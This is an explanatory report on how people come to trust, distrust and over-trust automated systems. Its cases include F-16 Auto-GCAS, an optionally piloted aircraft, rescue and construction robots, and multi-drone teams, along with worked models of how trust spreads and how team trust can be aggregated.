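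Pilots' acceptance of Auto-GCAS was a concern from the start, because the system takes the controls away from them and they can switch it off. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which are useless to an unconscious pilot, and their false alarms reduced pilots' trust. The designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, because pilots annoyed by the system might switch it off and lose its protection.

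To find out what would annoy pilots, the engineers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers could then work out how long before the last possible moment an automatic recovery could start without pilots regarding it as a nuisance. They call this interval the "nuisance budget". If it is 1.5 seconds, the system has that long to act.

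Earlier designers measured nuisance by height above the ground instead of time. An aircraft sinking from 300 metres at 10 metres a second would hit flat ground in 30 seconds, while one diving from the same height at 150 metres a second would hit it in two. A rule based on height alone would treat them the same and interrupt the first pilot needlessly.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in an automatic recovery system depended most on the absence of false alarms. The pilots had also seen the system work reliably in tests, and its pull-up was the manoeuvre they had learned themselves. They could tell when a recovery was coming because two arrows on the cockpit display move towards each other as it approaches. This very simple form of transparency may work well partly because a pilot can read it at a glance.

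Ordinary squadron pilots took longer to convince. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises three years of surveys and interviews between 2015 and 2018:

| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | varied, "moderate at best" |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | very high |

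In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS and had heard both good and bad stories about it. Early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with the system switched off. Even so, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) judged in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots generally trusted it appropriately. Many kept a healthy scepticism and blamed its faults on hardware. Being rescued by the system did not harm a pilot's reputation, which surprised the researchers.

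Lyons says the tipping point was the rescue of a student pilot, which was captured on video and had become "kind of legendary" by the third year. A later rescue of a student and an instructor, also on video, "sealed the deal". By then about two thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation, so their trust must have come largely from videos, colleagues' accounts and training.

Other changes besides the videos probably helped raise trust. Over the same period, the Air Force added Auto-GCAS to pilots' training and had them practise with a related system that they trigger themselves, which showed them what the recovery feels like. Engineers used the researchers' findings to improve Auto-GCAS, and in the third year a fix for its remaining unwanted activations was on the way. Survey responses also fell by almost half. If sceptics were the ones who stopped answering, the results would overstate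 the rise in trust.

### Why a rescue system is easier to trust

An emergency system such as Auto-GCAS can earn trust more easily than a drone that works alongside a firefighter all day. It has one job, and its success is obvious because the pilot survives. The alternative is usually a crash, so even a rough recovery looks good. Pilots also don't have to change how they fly to benefit from it.

The drone has many more chances than Auto-GCAS to make mistakes. Suppose both act correctly 99% of the time. If Auto-GCAS activates once in a pilot's career, 99 pilots in 100 will never experience a wrong activation. A drone that makes 200 decisions in a shift will get about two wrong. Some of these mistakes, such as reporting an occupied room as empty, may go unnoticed for hours.

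The F-16 case therefore shows that, under favourable conditions, professionals can come to trust a machine that takes control from them. It is weaker evidence of how much a firefighter would trust a drone that decides which rooms to search.

### A plane that can fly itself

An optionally piloted aircraft is closer to a full teammate because its software handles routine flying as well as emergencies. The Canadian company Ribbit fitted a two-seat light aircraft with software that can taxi, take off, cruise and land while a pilot on board or on the ground stands ready to take over. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023.

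Three engineers and two pilots from the test crew reviewed cockpit videos and flight data and estimated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software and how much trust the situation had required. A person takes over when the situation requires more trust than they have in the software. This applies Webb and Hunt's concept of "satisficing" trust minute by minute.

The requirement was lowest during taxiing and highest during landing. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the software. A sudden dip of the nose just after lift-off alarmed pilots even when it was safe. While cruising, the software always held its course more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride, and trust slowly rose.

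Pilots didn't always base their trust on performance, though. Some tests involved rocking the aircraft back and forth to measure how it responds. The pilots accepted bigger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

They also sometimes took over during taxiing because the software drove too slowly for them. Wang and colleagues say that impatience raised the amount of trust required, which seems a stretch, since a pilot who thinks the software is safe but slow has a reason to take over that has little to do with trust. The crew also based their estimates partly on when they had taken over and where their hands had been, so the estimates were bound to match the takeovers. The evidence is five people's recollections, in a paper written mostly by Ribbit's own staff, so it can't confirm the model, though it can help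 researchers decide what to measure next time.

### Trust between strangers

Ribbit's crew had years to get to know their aircraft. Rescue teams often have to work with people and machines they have never met, so they need "swift trust", the provisional trust that members of a temporary group give each other so they can get started.

*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment on trust in which two pipe-inspection rovers stopped responding to half of the participants for three minutes. Webb and colleagues looked for signs of trust in people's movements in the same experiment. The researchers recruited 20 members of the public on the spot at an arts venue in Bristol, plus a police officer and a firefighter. About two thirds had no experience with robots.

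Participants based their first impressions on whatever cues they had. One thought the rovers looked like well-made "little Mars Rovers", while another dismissed them as toys. A third trusted them, reasoning that a university wouldn't have brought in a machine it expected to fail. Most people preferred to call the blue rover, apparently because it set off in the same direction as they did. Some were convinced one rover was faster, although the two were identical.

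The outage made people message the rovers more, about 35 times compared with 12 in the group without an outage. They also took longer to finish, 8 minutes 28 seconds instead of 6 minutes 15, and did more of the inspections they could do alone. The number of joint inspections didn't differ significantly, so most people seem to have gone back to working with the rovers once the link returned, even though they trusted them less in the end than the other group did.

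The tablet had displayed a message about a possible communications problem, but each call during the outage brought up "Robot is unavailable", which some participants found rude. One participant first assumed a signal fault, then began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls. Another thought the rovers were being selfish, while others assumed the rovers had something more important to do. Ratings of the robots' integrity fell compared with the other group's.

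This matters for any team whose radio cuts out for minutes at a time, because people may treat a technical fault as bad character. A handset could reduce the problem by showing "No link to the robot since 14:02" instead of a message that sounds like a refusal. The experiment didn't test such wording, but several participants said a clear explanation would have helped restore their trust.

### After a mistake

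The rovers in Bristol never apologised, but the robot in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* did. In this experiment from December 2025, 30 students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot on two construction tasks. In one, it fetched foam bricks for a small wall. In the other, it counted the bricks left in a storage area. It succeeded once and failed once at each task. After each failure it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage:

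| Stage | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The students' trust score was 65.3 before they had seen the robot do anything. After the apology, 44% of the lost trust returned in the first task and 38% in the second. But the apology mostly improved ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was, and ratings of its competence recovered only partly.

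After one failure, 90% of the students would have given the robot another similar task, but only 63% would have after two. Most preferred to use it for fetching, partly because a wrong brick is easy to see and the robot can go back for the right one. Some wanted evidence, such as a photograph, when the robot counted things. A drone on the damaged site could likewise attach a picture to every report that a room is empty.

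The study also reports that the youngest students lost their regained trust fastest and that the apology lowered trust among the most pessimistic. These groups had only 12 and 5 members, so the patterns could easily be due to chance. A bigger problem is that the robot apologised to everyone. Trust might have recovered a little anyway once the shock of the failure wore off, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 44% was due to the apology.

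Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan dealt with this problem by pooling only studies that included a group whose robot did not try to repair trust. They found 22 such studies, with 3,763 participants (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Much of the recovery in the construction experiment might therefore have happened without the sad face.

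Trust is even harder to repair after repeated mistakes. University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, in which 240 people worked with a robot that responded to its mistakes with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. By the third mistake, none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. The construction study suggests that many people lose patience after two.

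Whether an explanation restores trust depends partly on why the teammate failed. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), an explanation restored every aspect of trustworthiness if the partner had made an error. If the partner had let the person down by choice, the explanation restored only the person's view of its ability and left doubts about its goodwill and integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners. A drone that leaves a firefighter to help a casualty has made a choice, so explaining the decision afterwards may not be enough. Agreeing on such priorities before the mission would probably be better.

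Studies disagree about how people respond when a robot denies a mistake. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denying a mistake, justifying it or promising to improve could each repair trust. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. Both findings can be right, since someone may keep using a robot whose denials bother them. Denial is a bad policy for a rescue robot either way, because the team needs to know when the robot has failed.

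*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let people down. Compensation was the most effective strategy. Compensating for a mistake comes closer to fixing the problem than apologising does. For example, a drone that missed a room could go back and search it before doing anything else.

None of this laboratory research shows how long repaired trust lasts. The construction sessions took up to two hours, and the final rating in each task came after only a short pause. The F-16 study covered a much longer period, and trust grew after early errors as the system kept saving pilots. In Guo and Yang's model, too, only further successes restore trust. It may also have helped that the F-16 pilots tended to blame hardware, since engineers can replace a faulty part.

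### Following a robot that has already failed

People can also trust a machine too much. In an experiment published in 2016 by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a robot led 26 participants, one at a time, to a meeting room, taking a roundabout route with half of them. While each participant was in the room, artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot, labelled as an emergency guide, was waiting outside and pointed to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it, although they could have left by the marked door they had come in through.

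The researchers then tried more obvious failures with smaller groups. In one, the robot pointed six people to a dark room whose entrance was partly blocked by furniture. Two followed its directions, two stayed beside the robot, and only two left the way they had come in.

These results are alarming, but they may not mean that people trusted the robot's navigation. The smoke left them little time to think, and the label suggested that someone responsible for the building had put the robot there for this purpose. Following it was also fairly reasonable in the main experiment, since there was an exit where it pointed. The study had no group that followed a human guide or a plain sign, so it can't show that people follow a robot more readily than either of those.

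In the same group's earlier computer simulations, by contrast, people who had seen a robot guide them badly were less likely to follow it in an emergency. The real building, the robot's physical presence or the smoke may explain the difference. The building experiment had few participants, all at one university, so it is hard to say how often people in a real fire would behave as its participants did.

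Two experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024 found excessive trust even without a physical emergency. Participants in a simulated drone operation had to decide whether targets were enemies or civilians and whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion. It disagreed at random, but participants changed their minds most of those times, and their decisions got worse. The targets were hard to identify and nobody could really die, so the result may partly reflect how readily people give up a guess.

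Experts can trust too much in a different way. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who believed Auto-GCAS would always save them might fly more recklessly, or use the two arrows to judge how low they could safely go. Ho and colleagues also found that the arrows could change how pilots fly. The display that helps pilots trust the system could therefore encourage them to rely on it in ways its designers did not intend.

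People who are frightened and don't know the area are probably the most likely to trust a machine too much, and many of the casualties on the damaged site are in that position. A rescue robot that has lost its position should therefore switch off its arrow rather than keep pointing. Telling people in advance that the robot can be wrong might help a little, but half of Robinette's participants had already seen it make mistakes and followed it anyway.

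### What the US Air Force hears about its uncrewed jets

The US Air Force now has to build trust in uncrewed jets such as the YFQ-44A. The account below is testimony, mostly from Frank Kendall, who was Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025 and spoke at a public discussion in July 2026. He is enthusiastic about the programme and no longer speaks for the Air Force.

Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) reports Kendall's view that pilots "have to accumulate a basis for trust over time". He thinks the best way to start is with simulators in which pilots fight alongside simulated uncrewed jets, because they can repeat a battle many more times than in the air. He says the side with uncrewed jets wins these simulations easily and loses no crewed fighters.

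Kendall also recalled asking a group developing tactics for the jets why there wasn't more resistance. A young fighter pilot replied, "Sir, these things are going to save our lives." This is a secondhand account of one pilot's remark, and the people developing the tactics are likely to be more enthusiastic than the average squadron. But it fits the F-16 study, in which belief in the system's benefits greatly increased trust.

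Simulated victories can justify only limited trust. A simulator might give the uncrewed jets perfect radio links or predictable enemies, and pilots could then learn to rely on the jets in situations where they will fail. Kendall wants to use the jets in Red Flag, a large air combat exercise in Nevada, but he worries that the service might use early setbacks as an excuse to pull back. The F-16 pilots' experience suggests that trust can survive early problems if engineers fix them and pilots can see the results.

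In Military Times' *'Let the AI do it'* (2026), Kendall describes riding in an F-16 that an AI flew in a mock fight against an experienced pilot. Whenever the aircraft dropped to the minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, the AI pulled up and went straight back into the manoeuvre. Kendall concluded that it was already as good as the best pilots at this task. He would let AI decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person, provided the Air Force has tested it enough to be confident in it.

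His most useful suggestion is to record when people step in during simulations and check whether they needed to. If a pilot overrides an uncrewed jet in 20 battles, and replays without the overrides show that it would have done as well or better in 15 of them, the pilot probably trusts it too little. If the replays also reveal ten of the jet's mistakes that the pilot let pass, the pilot trusts it too much in other situations, and the replays would show which ones.

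## Trust across teams with many members

Most experiments on trust pair one person with one machine. On the damaged site, each of the three people has 18 teammates, so together they must make 54 judgements about whom or what to trust. If the machines also estimate how far they can trust everyone else, the number rises to 342. A firefighter in a burning building can hardly keep 18 opinions up to date, so they may judge the drones as a group instead.

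Researchers call these two approaches component-specific trust and system-wide trust. If drone 4 misses a casualty, a firefighter with component-specific trust will trust drone 4 less and the other eleven as much as before. A firefighter with system-wide trust will trust all twelve less. Researchers call it the pull-down effect when one unreliable machine lowers trust in reliable ones.

### The pull-down effect

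Early experiments by Keller and Rice found that one inaccurate aid can lower people's trust in the others, using simple tasks such as judging gauges. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) found the same effect in a simulation where people supervised four drones that classified targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received information about performance, they rated the other drones as less trustworthy, even though those drones were always right. They also checked the software's answers more often, spent longer on each check, and were less accurate.

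Joseph Lyons and colleagues then looked for the effect in people who might command such drones, and didn't find it. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, each flew six missions with four simulated drones in a realistic cockpit simulator. All the drones worked perfectly in two missions, and one drone made an error in each of the other four. The pilots had to report anything unusual and then choose a drone to strike a target on the ground.

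In Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. If a pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. After each mission the pilots used seven-point scales to rate their trust and how demanding each drone had been.

The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. The pilots found it more demanding than the reliable ones, and they reported less workload for drones they trusted more.

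Expertise may explain why the pilots judged each drone separately, but the task also made this easy. They had to identify the faulty drone, and the controller told them if they missed it. Lagging in formation is also a fairly mild error, whereas the inaccurate drone in the 2016 experiment failed at its main job. The pilots' choice of drone for the strike doesn't show whether they judged the drones separately, because a pilot who had lost some trust in all four would still pick one of the three that hadn't failed. Lyons warns that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study.

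The researchers also tested whether making the drones look different would protect trust in the reliable ones. In some missions all four drones had the same name, "SNAKE" or "LION", and in others there were two of each, with suggested differences in what they could do. The names did not appear to influence the pilots' attitudes or choices. However, there was no pull-down effect for them to prevent, so the study can't show whether they would help people who do generalise from one drone to the others. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, instead used voices to separate the parts of a system, and found that the number of voices did not influence people's strategies for using it.

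People probably differ in how they judge a group. In an experiment by Chung and Yang, summarised in Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026), some participants let their trust in one agent spill over to another, while others judged each agent separately. A third group showed the opposite of spillover, contrast, in which a reliable agent looks better beside an unreliable one. Spillover was more common than contrast.

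### When one failure counts against the others

Trusting every drone less after one fails is reasonable if the others are likely to share the cause. For example, an operator has four drones and thinks there is a 10% chance that a drone's software has a serious flaw. A flawed drone misses half of the casualties in smoky rooms, and a sound one misses 2%. Before the mission, the operator should expect any of the drones to miss

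0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%

Then one drone misses a casualty. The probability that its software is flawed rises to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 74%

so the operator should now expect that drone to miss about 37% of casualties in smoke. What to expect of the other three depends on who wrote their software:

| | Drone that failed | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| All four run the same code | 37% | 37% |
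| Four independently built drones | 37% | 7% |

If the drones run the same code, one drone's failure in smoke is evidence about the whole group, and the operator should stop relying on any of the four in smoke. Later successes also count for the whole group. If the other three drones each find a casualty in a smoky room, the expected miss rate for all four falls to about 15%.

The calculation assumes that software caused the failure. If the drone failed because of dust on its lens, the other three may be fine even though they run the same code. Independently built drones can also fail together if they use the same map or satellite signal. So an operator needs to know what the drones have in common, which they can't learn from a name like "SNAKE".

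By this standard, the participants in the 2016 experiment seem to have generalised too much. They might have had good reason to doubt the other drones at first, but that reason would have weakened as those drones kept getting the answer right.

### How trust spreads between people

A firefighter who has never worked with drone 4 may still have heard the operator complain about it. The National Academies think reputation and gossip may matter more as AI systems take on more independent roles.

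Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams about how they reacted when a human or AI teammate expressed trust or distrust in an AI teammate. These opinions could spread more easily when the teammate who voiced them seemed trustworthy. Interviews can show how people explain a change of mind, but they can't measure how much anyone's trust changed.

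*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports on an online experiment and on an observational study in which people interacted with a physical AI. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust. This relationship disappeared when participants saw the teammate as less trustworthy. In the observational study, some of the agreement could have arisen because both people had watched the same AI.

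In an experiment with 64 people, pairs of friends and pairs of strangers worked with two drones on a simulated threat-detection task. In both kinds of pair, one partner's trust in a drone influenced the other's. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between friends and strangers, although friends trusted each other much more. Perhaps people don't assume that a good friend is a good judge of drones.

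Distrust of an AI teammate seems to spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams. Duan et al. found this in a laboratory experiment in which 40 people worked in linked teams of two humans and one AI on simulated reconnaissance missions. People formed their opinion of their own team's AI by working with it, but were more vulnerable to negative word of mouth from the other team. They also favoured their own team. The experiment had only ten pairs of linked teams, which is a small basis for conclusions about how teams affect each other.

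Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extend the Beta model of trust to include second-hand experience. In simplified form, when a firefighter learns that the operator trusts a drone less than they do, the firefighter's β rises by

w × (trust in the operator) × (own trust in the drone − operator's trust in the drone)

where w is a weight that differs between people. If the operator trusts the drone more than the firefighter does, α rises in the same way, with its own weight.

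Suppose the firefighter has α = 8 and β = 2, which gives a trust in the drone of 0.8, while the operator's trust in it is 0.3 and w is 4. If the firefighter's trust in the operator is 0.9, β rises by 4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.8 and the firefighter's trust in the drone falls to 0.68. If the firefighter's trust in the operator is 0.2, trust in the drone falls to 0.77. The model can also represent distrust spreading more easily than trust, by giving bad news a larger weight than good news. *Enabling Team of Teams* tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for targets with two drones, and the model predicted their trust significantly better than a baseline model.

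Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, simulated team members who used automation and talked to each other about it. Even though they talked, the members' levels of trust did not converge, and small early differences could lead to very different final levels. In a real team, for example, someone who has a bad first day with a drone might stop using it and never see it do better. Renata and Lee report that their results are consistent with data from people, but a simulation can't show how often real teams diverge. They suggest structured debriefs or a shared display of feedback on the automation, so that everyone has the same evidence.

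### From trust in members to trust in the team

A team leader also has to decide whether to trust the whole team with a job. The simplest rule is to average the trust in each member. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) instead adopts the working hypothesis that the weakest member limits trust in the whole team.

If an operator's trust in three drones is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the average is 0.73 and the weakest-member rule gives 0.4. A mission that requires trust of 0.7 could therefore start under the averaging rule but not under the weakest-member rule. Hunt and colleagues soften their rule by requiring enough trust only in the members that an action needs, so the two more trusted drones could start any job that doesn't involve the third.

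Which rule works better depends on how the job combines the drones' work. If we treat each number as the chance that a drone does its part, and assume that the drones fail independently, the same team gets very different results:

| Job | Result |
|---|---|
| Each drone searches its own room | 73% of rooms searched properly, on average |
| All three must relay a signal in a chain | 32% chance of success |
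| All three search the same room, and one success is enough | 99% chance of success |

The average is right for the first job. The weakest-member rule comes closest for the relay chain, but it still overestimates the chance of success because the other two links can also fail. Both rules greatly underestimate the chance of success for the third job. If shared software made the two good drones always fail in the same rooms, its chance of success would drop from 99% to 94%.

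In the 2023 proposal, each member also keeps a record of how its teammates behave. This record becomes their reputation, and members could share it. A robot that uses its own battery power to help a teammate would gain a better reputation than one that conserves power when others need it. With shared records, a newly arrived drone would not have to learn about 18 teammates from scratch. But sharing would also let machines spread distrust as people do, and a captured drone could use it to discredit the others.

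Agreement among team members about whom to trust may also matter. Chung et al. studied 30 teams of two people and two software agents that moved coloured blocks. Teams had two fully reliable agents, two that worked half the time, or one of each. Teams that finished faster tended to have higher trust in the team and closer agreement between people's trust ratings. But reliable agents would probably make teams both faster and more trusting, so this doesn't show that trust or agreement improves performance.

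### Warmth and competence in swarms

People judge each other largely by competence (ability) and warmth (friendly intentions). Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, tested whether people judge robot swarms the same way. Ten simulated robots had to find a hidden area in a square arena and all get inside it as quickly as possible. A robot that found the area kept exploring for a set time while broadcasting the location to its neighbours, then went there itself.

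The researchers varied the robots' speed, the distance they kept from each other and how long they broadcast. This produced 125 versions of the swarm, which took between 13 and 103 seconds to finish. Ninety people each watched 15 versions and rated them on seven-point scales for warmth, competence and how much they would prefer that team.

Longer broadcasts made a swarm seem warmer, with ratings about 0.7 points higher at 16 seconds than with no broadcast. Participants saw the robots as helping each other, and one mentioned robots "not going to the target straight away". Wider spacing made a swarm seem more competent, by about 0.6 points across the range tested. Speed had no significant effect on either rating, although it affected how quickly the swarms finished.

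People's preferences followed their impressions of a swarm's competence and warmth much more closely than its actual performance. With each factor measured in standard deviations, the coefficients were 0.92 for perceived competence, 0.74 for warmth and 0.12 for performance. These figures exaggerate the difference, however, because the same people rated competence, warmth and preference, and someone who likes a swarm may rate it higher on everything. The 0.12 also leaves out any effect that performance had through people's impressions, for example if a fast finish made a swarm look competent.

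In a second experiment, 16 people each steered one of the ten robots and earned 50 pence for every successful round. Their ratings broadly matched the observers', but swarms that observers had rated high on both qualities scored lower, and those rated low on both scored higher. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the shift to being part of the team. Some of it is probably regression to the mean. They had chosen the swarms using ratings from only about eleven observers each, and extreme averages tend to move towards the middle when new people rate the same swarms.

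An operator could easily favour a swarm that looks helpful over one that finds casualties sooner, so a fire service should compare search times before asking its crews which swarm they prefer. Neither experiment measured trust, though, and participants in the second weren't asked which swarm they preferred.

### Taking back too many machines

An operator who loses trust in a group may take control of machines that were working well. Suppose an operator supervises six drones, and each needs 10 seconds of attention after every 90 seconds of working alone. Supervising all six takes 60% of the operator's time. After one drone fails, the operator leaves it alone for only 40 seconds between 10-second checks. The total rises to 70%, and people's performance suffers above about that level. If the operator starts checking all six drones that often, the total reaches 120%, and some drones will go unattended.

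The 2016 experiment suggests that this problem is real, since its participants checked more and were less accurate. Work may also shift to people. In another study, summarised by Purdue University, mixed-team leaders' trust in humans stayed stable, but their trust in AI agents fell when an agent lacked ability, and fell further when it lacked integrity. On the damaged site, a leader who reacts this way might send a firefighter into rooms that eleven working drones could have searched.

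When a drone fails, a better display could limit the overreaction by listing the other drones that share the suspected part, such as a camera or software version. If the fault only appears in smoke, the operator could withdraw those drones from smoky rooms and leave them searching the clear ones. The operator should be just as specific on the radio and say "drone 4 missed someone in thick smoke", which gives the firefighters something to check, rather than "the drones are missing people", which could make them distrust all twelve.
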